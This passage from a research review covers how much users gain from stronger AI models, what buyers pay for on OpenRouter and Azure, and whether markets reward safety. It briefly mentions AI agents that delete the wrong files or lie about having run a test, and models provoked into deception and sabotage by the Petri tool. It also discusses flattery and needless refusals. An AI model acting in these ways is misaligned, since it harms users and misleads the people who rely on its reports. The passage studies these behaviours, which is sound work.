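*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much of the accuracy gap between two models remains when people use them. In the study, 650 crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Without users, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The gap fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves.

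The gap between GPT-4o and Llama narrowed for two reasons when people used them. People left out information when they typed in the questions, which helps explain why those using GPT-4o did worse at mathematics than GPT-4o alone. They also sometimes caught the model's mistakes, which helped Llama's users more because Llama made more of them.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the stronger model may not have helped more. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew worked with it more effectively, although they were no better at solving the problems alone. Two users can therefore get quite different results from the same model.

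In professional work, the gap in quality between what people produce with stronger and weaker models can disappear. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or without AI. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report, took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work on a seven-point scale, and participants received double the $15 fee for a grade of 5 or more.

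For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also graded what the models produced alone. The average grade of this work rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and the strongest models scored between 5 and 6. People working without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.35, whether their model was weak or strong. People improved the weak models' work, but those using the strongest models handed in worse work than the models produced alone.

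Merali suggests that people aimed for a fixed standard and stopped when they reached it. That would explain why they did not improve a strong model's draft, but not why they made it worse, especially as many could have earned the bonus by submitting it unchanged. They may not have recognized how good the draft was. They may also have described the task to the model less completely than Merali did when testing it alone.

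A person using an AI can do worse than the AI would alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to frontier models beat those without it on seven of eight tests but often did worse than the models alone.

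### Where better models did help

The professionals in Merali's study worked faster with newer models, but their work was no better. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task, which few people would notice without timing themselves. The 8% may overstate the benefit of a newer model, because Merali treated the group without AI as if it had a model from November 2022. Part of the trend may therefore come from having any AI at all. The effect of training compute by itself, about 6% for a tenfold increase, was not statistically significant.

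Translators gained more in an earlier trial, which Merali (2024) published under the same main title. In it, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, or a quarter of a point out of seven. Translators who had been slow on a test without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster ones.

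Quality rose for translators but not for consultants, perhaps because translators can more easily give the model the information it needs and check its output. A translator can paste in the original text, which supplies most of that information, and can check the translation because they know both languages. A consultant has to explain what the client wants and then judge a report that could be good or bad in many ways. Merali did not test this explanation.

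People may also learn to ask more of a more capable model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their descriptions, and did not tell them which they had. Each person received four dollars and made at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus of eight dollars.

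People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.19 standard deviations on an automatic measure of similarity. If scores follow a normal curve, an image from a DALL-E 3 user would score higher than one from a DALL-E 2 user about 55% of the time. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote 24% longer descriptions and reused and refined their earlier attempts more often.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the descriptions, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' descriptions through DALL-E 3. Writing Q(model, descriptions) for the average similarity, the total gain splits into two parts:

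gain = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

Switching to the better model with unchanged descriptions accounted for 51% of the gain. The descriptions that people wrote for the better model accounted for nearly all the rest. Those descriptions brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so people had adapted to a capability that the older model lacked, without knowing which model they were using.

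Arena's blind comparisons send the same prompt to both models, so the votes mostly miss any gain from people learning to ask the stronger model for more. A user who switches models may see little difference on the first day and more after a few weeks. However, the experiment covered only one upgrade, between image generators that are now old. Its participants could also judge every attempt at a glance by comparing it with the target, which someone with a legal question cannot do.

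Having GPT-4 automatically rewrite people's descriptions removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, because GPT-4 added details or changed the meaning when people wanted an exact copy.

### When agents gather the information themselves

A chatbot has only what its user types, but an agent can open the relevant files, search the web, run a program and try again if it fails. It relies less on the user's description if it can find the missing information, and less on the user's judgment if it can test its own work. Users should therefore benefit more from a stronger model when it works as an agent than when it works as a chatbot.

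In Merali's 2025 trial, some tasks involved several programs or long documents, but participants had only a chat window and had to carry out most of the steps themselves. AI raised their earnings by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. Newer models did not make people significantly faster at the tasks with several programs or long documents.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market in which AI agents did nearly everything for their users. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for them without further human involvement. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

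Opus, the stronger model, got better results than Haiku. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06, where 4 was the fair midpoint). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

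The participants were volunteers from Anthropic's staff, and the sums were small. But the trial distinguishes people's results from their perception of them more clearly than most trials do, and it suggests that people represented by a weaker agent could lose money without complaining. Fable 5 users in METR's pilot worked faster, which also fits the idea that users benefit more from a stronger model when the work is technical and the result is easy to measure.

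Agents still depend on people for information that exists nowhere else. One of the Anthropic employees ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because the one he owned had not come up in the short interview. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject.

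When the user has information the AI needs, the AI can interview them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with 2,069 patients in China, a chatbot took patients' histories and wrote reports for the specialists they were about to see. Patients who used the chatbot had 28.7% shorter consultations and found communication easier than patients who did not. According to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, the reports that specialists received on the other patients contained only age and sex, so the trial does not show that the chatbot takes a better history than a nurse would.

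A second system, AMIE, interviewed patients at a US primary care clinic and suggested possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans similar in overall quality to the doctors', although AMIE could not see the patients' medical records. Neither study compared a stronger model with a weaker one, but both show that patients can give an AI useful information when it leads the conversation.

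Handing more of the work to AI can also make results worse. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which AI agents made customer service faster but lowered its quality in the chats they were eligible to handle.

Some tasks also end with physical work that a software agent cannot do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do hands-on laboratory work with or without access to AI models. Those with access were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks, though they probably got further through the intermediate steps.

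## Whether buyers pay for more capable models

Purchases are a second kind of evidence on whether people value extra capability. Unlike someone who gives a model a high rating, a business that picks an expensive model pays more for every request.

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Developers choose a model, pay for each token it reads or writes, and can easily switch to another. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter's figures with records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which sells access to models in a similar way.

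### Who these buyers are

OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, many of them at young companies. Azure's are probably larger and more established, but the Azure records end in June 2025 and mostly cover OpenAI's models. Neither source includes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, for free or for a monthly fee. Someone using an app built on OpenRouter may not know which model answers them, because the developer often chooses it.

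OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter's data cover about 2% of the tokens that AI models process worldwide each month.

Developers can detect differences that an individual would miss. In the earlier example, a person with mostly easy tasks needed about 760 tasks per model to notice that one model failed half as often as the other. A developer whose app handles 2,000 requests a day could run that test in a day, provided they can tell which answers were right. So if app developers pay extra for a more capable model, that does not show that ordinary users would notice the difference.

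### How much capability buyers used in 2025

Demirer and colleagues measured capability with an index that combines eight tests, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7. But half of all tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% from models scoring about 0.6 or less. Use on Azure was not concentrated on the strongest models either.

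The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. People also used much weaker models for role-play, in which a model acts as a character. Demirer and colleagues describe programmers as using models close to the frontier, but even their average was well below the best score. One reason may be Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model from xAI that gained a huge share of use within a week of its release in August 2025, partly because a popular coding app offered it free.

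Buyers did not always pay more where mistakes seem to matter more. People working on search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Legal users were quick to adopt new models, so they may have found recent cheap ones good enough.

These figures measure use in tokens, so a million tokens from a cheap model count as much as a million from an expensive one. Frontier models probably accounted for a larger share of spending than of tokens.

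Buyers moved to better models. The median score of the tokens they used rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year, while the average price of input stayed near a dollar per million tokens. Over two years, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold. Buyers could have kept the capability they already had and cut their bills drastically, but many spent about as much per token and got a stronger model. According to the 2026 version of the paper, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

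Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and use of the new model rose by about as much as use of the old one fell. This shows that buyers will take more capability at the same price, but not that they would pay more for it. Many buyers stayed with Claude 3.7, either because switching takes work or because they preferred something about it that tests do not measure.

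### The premium for closed models

People can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and competition among them pushes its price down. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same index score. The 2026 version of the paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also found a discount of about 90%.

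Most buyers still chose closed models in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied usage on OpenRouter from May to September of that year. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue, and cost about six times as much as open ones. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the open-weight models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. The average time for new open-weight models to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

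Comparing Arena scores as percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. Nagle and Yue report that open-weight models reached 97% of closed models' scores, but only the difference in points predicts how often voters will prefer one model to another. If a closed model scores 1,450, a model with 97.25% of that score is 40 points behind, and voters should prefer the closed model 56% of the time, which is still a modest lead.

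Some buyers paid more for a model that scored lower. The open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test (75% against 67%) and on a programming test (52% against 46%). It cost $0.18 per million input tokens, against $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that if everyone in this position switched to a better and cheaper open-weight model, average prices would fall by about 70% and test scores would rise by 14%. The same saving across the whole market would be about $25 billion a year.

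That estimate leaves out the cost of switching, and it assumes that the tests measure what buyers need. The programming test consists of competition puzzles, which are very different from changing a large existing program. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the closed models that seemed a bad buy, but programmers were spending heavily on Anthropic's models at the time. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a report by OpenRouter and one of its investors, found that Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of programming spending on OpenRouter for most of the period it studied. Those programmers may have known something about the models that the puzzles did not measure.

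### How buyers respond to prices

Price elasticity is the percentage by which the amount people buy changes when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is −1.11. If the price changes from p to q, use is multiplied by

(q / p)^(−1.11)

At the estimated price elasticity, a 10% price cut would raise use by about 12% and total spending by only about 1%. The true elasticity could plausibly be between about −0.7 and −1.5.

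This estimate does not show how much buyers would pay for a stronger model, because it compares companies that host the same open-weight model. Many buyers did not move to the cheapest host, even though the model is identical and OpenRouter's software takes price into account when it chooses a host automatically. This suggests that many buyers do not follow prices closely or care about other things, such as speed. Hosts that took longer to begin answering were used slightly less.

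*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a supervised student project at New York University, examines which models buyers see as alternatives. It groups models by developer and by tier, such as flagship or budget, and estimates how a price rise for one group affects the use of others. A 10% rise would increase the use of each other group of the same type, open-weight or closed, by about 1.2%, and the use of each group of the other type by less than 0.1%.

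Lisk allowed for differences in Arena scores, so buyers seem to treat open-weight and closed models as different products even when blind voters rate them about equally. The contrast remained when Lisk changed the assumed size of the market, which is not known from the data. The estimated response to a group's own price changed more, from −0.78 to −1.10, when Lisk assumed a smaller market.

### The rise of open-weight models in 2026

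By mid-2026, open-weight models had overtaken closed models in traffic on OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put their share at 69% of the tokens that could be matched to a named model. Businesses were part of this change. Quartz (2026) reported that US companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

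OpenRouter's own rankings from late October show the same pattern. Over 30 days, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 166 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as Claude Opus 5.5. The DeepSeek model is mid-tier, well behind the leader in Arena's web-app votes. In the week of October 19, companies known mainly for open-weight models received about 48% of requests. This is only a rough guide to the open-weight share, because OpenRouter does not mark which models are open-weight.

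| Period | What the share measures | Open-weight share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | Tokens | 27% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| May to September 2025 | Tokens | 21% | Nagle and Yue |
| August 2025 | Tokens | 45% | Demirer and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Tokens | 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | Tokens | 25% | Lisk |
| Mid-2026, one week | Tokens from named models | 69% | Tunguz |
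| October 2026, one week | Requests to six mainly open-weight developers | 48% | OpenRouter |

The sources disagree about the open-weight share in 2025. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that it stayed below 30%, but later give 45% for August. Nagle and Yue's weekly figures for that summer never went above about 30%. The teams may have classified models or treated free use differently. The October figure counts requests and sorts them by developer, so it does not show that the share fell after the summer. Still, the rise between 2025 and mid-2026 is larger than any of these discrepancies.

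Higher token use does not necessarily mean higher spending. OpenRouter warns that its rankings measure neither users nor spending, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same work. Some of the most-used models are also free. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra processed slightly more tokens in those 30 days than Opus 5.5, but because it was free, its usage does not show what anyone would pay for it.

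A rough calculation shows how different the two measures can be. If open-weight models have a share s of tokens and cost a fraction r of the closed models' price, closed models' share of spending is

(1 − s) / (1 − s + s × r)

Nagle and Yue's figures for 2025 imply that closed models received 96% of spending, which matches the revenue share they found. If open-weight models now handle 69% of traffic, closed models would still receive most of the spending. Their share would be 73% if open-weight models still cost a sixth as much as comparable closed models, and 57% if they cost a third as much, as NeuronFeed reports from a Mozilla study.

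Large companies may be moving in the other direction. According to Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), open-weight models' share of enterprise work fell despite their much lower prices. Wing, a venture capital firm, takes this finding from another, Menlo Ventures. The finding and the OpenRouter figures could both be true, because big firms often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, while OpenRouter attracts people who want to try many models. Wing also cites estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $65 billion in 19 months. Anthropic's best models are closed and expensive, so many customers evidently think they are worth the price.

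### When the cheaper model is the better buy

Buyers now face a choice between more capable models and cheaper ones such as Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1, 2026. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

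Whether Opus is worth the extra money depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the stronger model succeeds at rate s and costs c per task, the weaker one succeeds at rate r and costs d, and each failure costs the buyer L. The stronger model is the better buy when

(s − r) × L > c − d

If Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo costs 10 cents, Opus is worth buying when a failure costs more than $4.50. For a programmer whose time is worth $60 an hour, that is less than five minutes of extra work. On easy tasks, where the success rates might be 99% and 98%, a failure would have to cost more than $90. Even a buyer who can tell the models apart may therefore have good reason to use Opus for programming and a cheap model for translation.

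Buyers who can spot failures can instead try Ergo first and send only the failed tasks to Opus. If Opus can do everything Ergo can, the success rate stays at 85%, but the average cost falls from $1 to 45 cents. Few firms seem to have divided their work this way in 2025. In the Azure data, more than half used only one model in any given month, and most of the rest gave more than 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting with the other models.

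### Poor information or hidden qualities

Buyers who paid more for closed models in 2025 may have been unable to judge the alternatives, or they may have valued things the tests did not measure. Buyers who knew they could not see a difference would have chosen the cheapest model. So poor information explains why buyers paid more only if they took a high price or a famous name as a sign of quality.

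Some buyers probably choose models for reasons other than capability. Nagle and Yue suggest that managers choose well-known suppliers because nobody will blame them for it, and that many buyers do not keep up with new models. They have also met organizations that think using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreigners could intercept requests to a foreign model even if it ran on the organization's own computers. MIT Sloan quotes Nagle distinguishing misconceptions from valid concerns, such as the cost of switching.

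Some buyers of poor-value closed models could have switched to a better and cheaper closed model, which is the clearest sign of inattention. Distrust of open-weight models cannot explain why they didn't switch, although the expense or effort of switching might. A firm that uses only one model is also unlikely to find out that another would suit it better.

There is also good evidence that buyers notice qualities that tests miss. Tunguz (2025) reports from OpenRouter's data that most models lost 60% to 70% of their users within a month, so developers were trying models and rejecting them. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40% to 50% of their users, while GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1 kept 25% to 35%. People who stay with a model after trying others have probably found that it suits their work. Demirer and colleagues also found that no model led in every type of use, and that models with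 similar index scores were often preferred for different uses.

Not all of these qualities are capabilities. Role-play made up about half of open-weight use in 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues think one attraction is that open-weight models often have weaker content filters. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May to 42% by late 2025. These users were choosing models with fewer restrictions, which doesn't show whether anyone would pay for a safer one. Country of origin also matters to some buyers. Amazon is marketing Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, although China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests.

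Open-weight models may have gained share in 2026 because buyers discovered that they had been overpaying, or because the newer open-weight models were more reliable in ways that the old tests did not measure. New customers with large amounts of simple work could also have raised the share without any existing customer switching. But such a quick change suggests that loyalty to closed models was weak, at least among OpenRouter's customers, who can switch easily.

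The best evidence that buyers notice better models and pay for them comes from programming. Programmers use stronger models than other buyers, have spent heavily on Anthropic's models, and can often check whether the code works. For trivia and translation, models may differ little because of the ceiling effect, so buyers' preference for cheap ones looks sensible rather than uninformed. In both cases, though, the buyers are mostly businesses and developers.

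Ordinary consumers rarely face this choice. A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether they ask for a recipe or for help with a hard programming problem, and most users pay nothing. Demirer and colleagues say the ideal way to measure how readily people substitute one model for another would be to randomly give some users access to a model and withhold it from others, but they had no such experiment.

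## Whether buyers would pay for safer models

If buyers will happily use a weaker model for much of their work, a safer model that gives up a little capability might sell just as well. The argument has three steps:

1. Safeguards make a model less capable or more expensive.
2. Users barely notice the lost capability.
3. So a developer can add safeguards and lose few customers.

Step 2 is only about capability, but buyers notice at once if safeguards raise the price. People who can't tell a capable model from a less capable one may be even worse at telling a safe one from a dangerous one, in which case they have no reason to accept the higher price. So the argument works best when a safeguard's only drawback is a loss of capability that users don't notice. Even then, the developer only avoids losing customers. To win customers with safety, it needs buyers who can see that its model is safer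 and who care enough to choose it.

Aaronson and Moreno (2026) are more hopeful. They suggest that companies more committed to their users' welfare may gain an advantage with safety-conscious consumers and businesses, because people won't use technology they don't trust. But trust depends on what people believe about a product, so a company can win it without making the product safer.

### What safeguards cost

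Safeguards can make a model more expensive, slower or less capable, a drawback often called the alignment tax. A second model that checks every answer makes each request more expensive and probably slower. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it refuse some harmless ones too, which researchers call over-refusal. Testing a model before release adds a one-time expense and delays the product.

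Some of these costs shrink per user as a developer grows. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety tests. That is about eight cents per user for a service with 1.2 billion users, about ChatGPT's weekly total, but $100 per user for a company with a million. By contrast, a checking model might add 10% to the cost of every request, whatever the developer's size. If a developer raised prices by 10% to cover this and buyers saw no other difference, use would fall by about 10%, based on the price elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated.

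Some safety training seems to reduce helpfulness very little. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describe an experiment that trained GPT-4o on a few hundred artificial examples of how someone who asks "what if everyone did this?" would act in simple economic games. The model's score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, rose from 0.22 to 0.84. It also did slightly better on over-refusal, and its tendency to make up facts did not change. This is weak evidence of how much capability frontier models would lose to safeguards today, because GPT-4o is an old model and the experiment did not test long technical jobs, where a loss of capability would matter most.

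### Quality that buyers cannot see

A chatbot's advice on diet or savings is a credence good, which means buyers may not be able to judge its quality even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. Car repair is another example, since a driver whose mechanic replaced three parts may never know whether the car needed all three. By contrast, a shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine by drinking it.

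Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). In the first, which covers the repair example, drivers can tell whether the car now works but not whether they paid for more than they needed. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't observe whether they got it, as with tuna caught without harming dolphins. Severe AI risks fit the second sense more closely. Someone may want a model that would never help a stranger build a weapon, but its answers to their own questions would look the same whether or not it would help the stranger.

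Hidden quality can destroy a market even if everyone in it behaves sensibly, as Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed with used cars. Suppose that cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and that buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Every car should then change hands. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, known as lemons, so all the cars sell at the same price. If that price is $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. A lower price doesn't help, because more owners of good cars then refuse to sell. At any price p up to $2,000, the average car is worth

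1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer, so no cars are sold at all.

Instead of leaving the market, an AI developer can stay and spend less on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 a year per user and saves each user $10 in expected harm. Every user should want it. But if users can't tell which developers have it, a developer without it can make the same promises and charge $5 less. Akerlof observed that in markets like this "the returns for good quality accrue mainly to the entire group" of sellers, so each has an incentive to let the others pay for it.

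In Akerlof's used-car example, sellers know whether their cars are lemons, but an AI developer may not know how likely its own model is to cause a disaster. If buyers and sellers are equally uncertain about the cars, they do sell, because owners of good cars then have no special reason to keep them off the market. Likewise, if nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster, models will keep selling, but no developer will earn more for reducing that risk.

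Buyers may not learn much from experience. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) paid 330 people to make 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality. Without labels, participants hardly learned how common the low-quality systems were. They used AI too little when these systems were rare and too much when they were common. But the ten systems changed after every decision, so participants, unlike real users, could not find a good one and stick with it.

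### Which kinds of safety buyers notice

Users notice a model's refusals and tone in their first few conversations, but they don't always like the safer version. Refusals annoy people who wanted help, and some people who use AI for role-play seem to choose open-weight models because their filters are weaker. When OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering than GPT-4o, many users complained that it was cold.

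Telling people about a problem with an AI's tone may not change how they respond to it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that flattered them. A label warning of the flattery and its effects slightly lowered people's ratings of the AI's answers, by 0.14 standard deviations. But it didn't make them feel less understood, and it had little effect on how much the AI's advice swayed them.

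Users discover a model's data leaks and damaging errors only after using it. Reputation can improve quality in markets like this. Dulleck and colleagues cite experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which sellers provided better quality when they could build a reputation, and better still when they also had to compete. People would probably stop using a model that often lost their files.

Rare harms are much harder to learn from. If one model has a 1% yearly chance of causing its user a serious loss and another has a 0.5% chance, a user of the worse model would go a century between losses on average. By the standards used in the earlier examples, detecting the difference would take about 4,700 people using each model for a year. A large company or an insurer could collect that much data, but a household could not.

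Severe failures may be so rare that almost no user ever sees one. If a user's yearly chance of a disaster were one in a million with one model and one in two million with another, detecting the difference would take 47 million users of each model and about 70 disasters in total. Buying the safer model also might not protect the buyer. If a terrorist uses a rival's model to make a weapon, people who paid for the safer one are in as much danger as everyone else.

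### What a smaller risk is worth

The value of a safer model to its buyer depends on how much risk it removes and who would have suffered the harm. If the model cuts the yearly chance of a loss L from p to q, and a share k of the loss would fall on the buyer, it is worth

(p − q) × L × k

a year to that buyer. Take a 1% yearly chance of a $2,000 loss. These inputs are purely illustrative. Halving the chance is worth $10 a year if the whole loss would fall on the buyer. If nine-tenths of it would fall on other people, the safer model is worth only $1 a year to the buyer, or about eight cents a month.

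A safeguard that costs $5 per subscriber a year and prevents $10 of harm would be worth having. With 100 million subscribers, it would cost $500 million a year and prevent $1 billion of harm. But if most of that harm would have fallen on other people, self-interested subscribers would pay only $100 million for it, or $1 each.

Even small inconveniences can outweigh these sums. If needless refusals by the safer model waste one minute a month, someone whose time is worth $60 an hour loses $12 a year, which is more than the $10 benefit. A buyer who thinks the safety claim has a one-in-four chance of being true should also pay only a quarter as much, or $2.50 instead of $10 and 25 cents instead of $1.

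Some buyers would pay more because they dislike risk or care about other people. Businesses may also have much more to lose. For a company with a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million loss, halving the risk is worth $100,000 a year, enough to pay someone to investigate the developer's claims.

### Experiments on paying for safety

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people bid real money for protection against data leaks. The 610 participants first chose between a standard basket of products and a more valuable one selected by an AI that needed their personal data. If the data leaked, a pricing program could use it to charge them more. Participants then bid for a label that would remove this risk from a second round. Nobody had a financial reason to bid more than 15 coins, worth 30 cents. The average bid was 17.7 coins among people who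 had used the AI and 13.6 among those who had not.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people are willing to pay for data security. But bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so random bids would also have averaged 15. Bids were about the same in a comparison group that risked a random surcharge instead of a leak, so participants may have been paying to avoid losing money, with little concern for their privacy. Real labels would probably attract lower bids, because the label in the study was perfect and the losses were immediate and easy to understand.

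People who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins, while those who learned that they had to pay the surcharge did not. So an incident can make people value protection more. People who had suffered a leak were also more likely than others to use the AI in the second round, so the leak did not seem to put them off it. But only people who had chosen the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, and they probably liked it more to begin with.

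Other studies cover what people want from chatbots more broadly. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, had 1,989 Americans rate hypothetical chatbots. Privacy affected demand, and interest rose sharply when the chatbot was free. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a larger experiment where about 5,000 US adults would choose between assistants that differ in provider, performance, access conditions and price. The public description does not mention safety among these features.

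These experiments provide some evidence of demand for privacy, but none measures what people would pay to reduce the risk of a severe failure. A vendor's survey showing that its customers value safety would not be good evidence of what they would pay, because respondents don't have to spend anything to say they value it and the vendor benefits from that answer. A better test would offer real customers the same model with and without an independently verified safeguard, at different prices.

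### Whether competition rewards alignment

Competition may push developers toward safety even if nobody pays extra for it. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given developers a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. One such tool is Petri, an AI agent that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehavior from a model in realistic conversations, which another model then scores. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress but calls xAI "a different story altogether".

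Rinehart gives no sales figures, but reliable models probably sell better. A company will not keep paying for an agent that deletes the wrong files or lies about having run a test. Training a model not to do these things makes it safer and more useful, and customers can often see the improvement. Competition should therefore reduce the misbehavior that customers run into most often.

The same incentive is weaker for tone, because some users prefer flattery. It is also weaker for leaks that nobody traces back to the model. It is weakest for rare severe failures, because an honest customer gets no better service from a model that would refuse to help terrorists and is unlikely to see misbehavior that occurs once in ten million conversations. Buyers also did not seem to avoid xAI. Grok 4.1 was level with Claude Opus 4.5 in Arena's general votes, and Grok Code Fast 1 quickly gained a large share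 of use on OpenRouter.

Falling test scores also don't show that customers caused the improvement, since developers may have acted out of concern about the risks or to avoid regulation. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue when models become much more capable.

Business customers have a more direct reason to care about safety, because a model's mistakes often cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. But the developer may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every firm and it recovers only part of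 that benefit in fees.

In Tsoy's model, a firm's accident costs fall as it collects more safety training data. If n is the amount of data, each unit costs λ, and accident costs are proportional to b/n^β, the firm's best choice is

n = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents and A measures how strongly the firm's profits depend on its costs. When β is 1, n rises with the square root of b. If the firm bears only a tenth of the cost of accidents, b falls to a tenth and the firm collects about 32% as much data. Accidents then become about 3.2 times as common.

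Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy assumes that extra safety work does not make an AI model less useful, and that firms know how safe their AI model is. The results therefore apply best to businesses that can track their own accidents.

### Audits and certification

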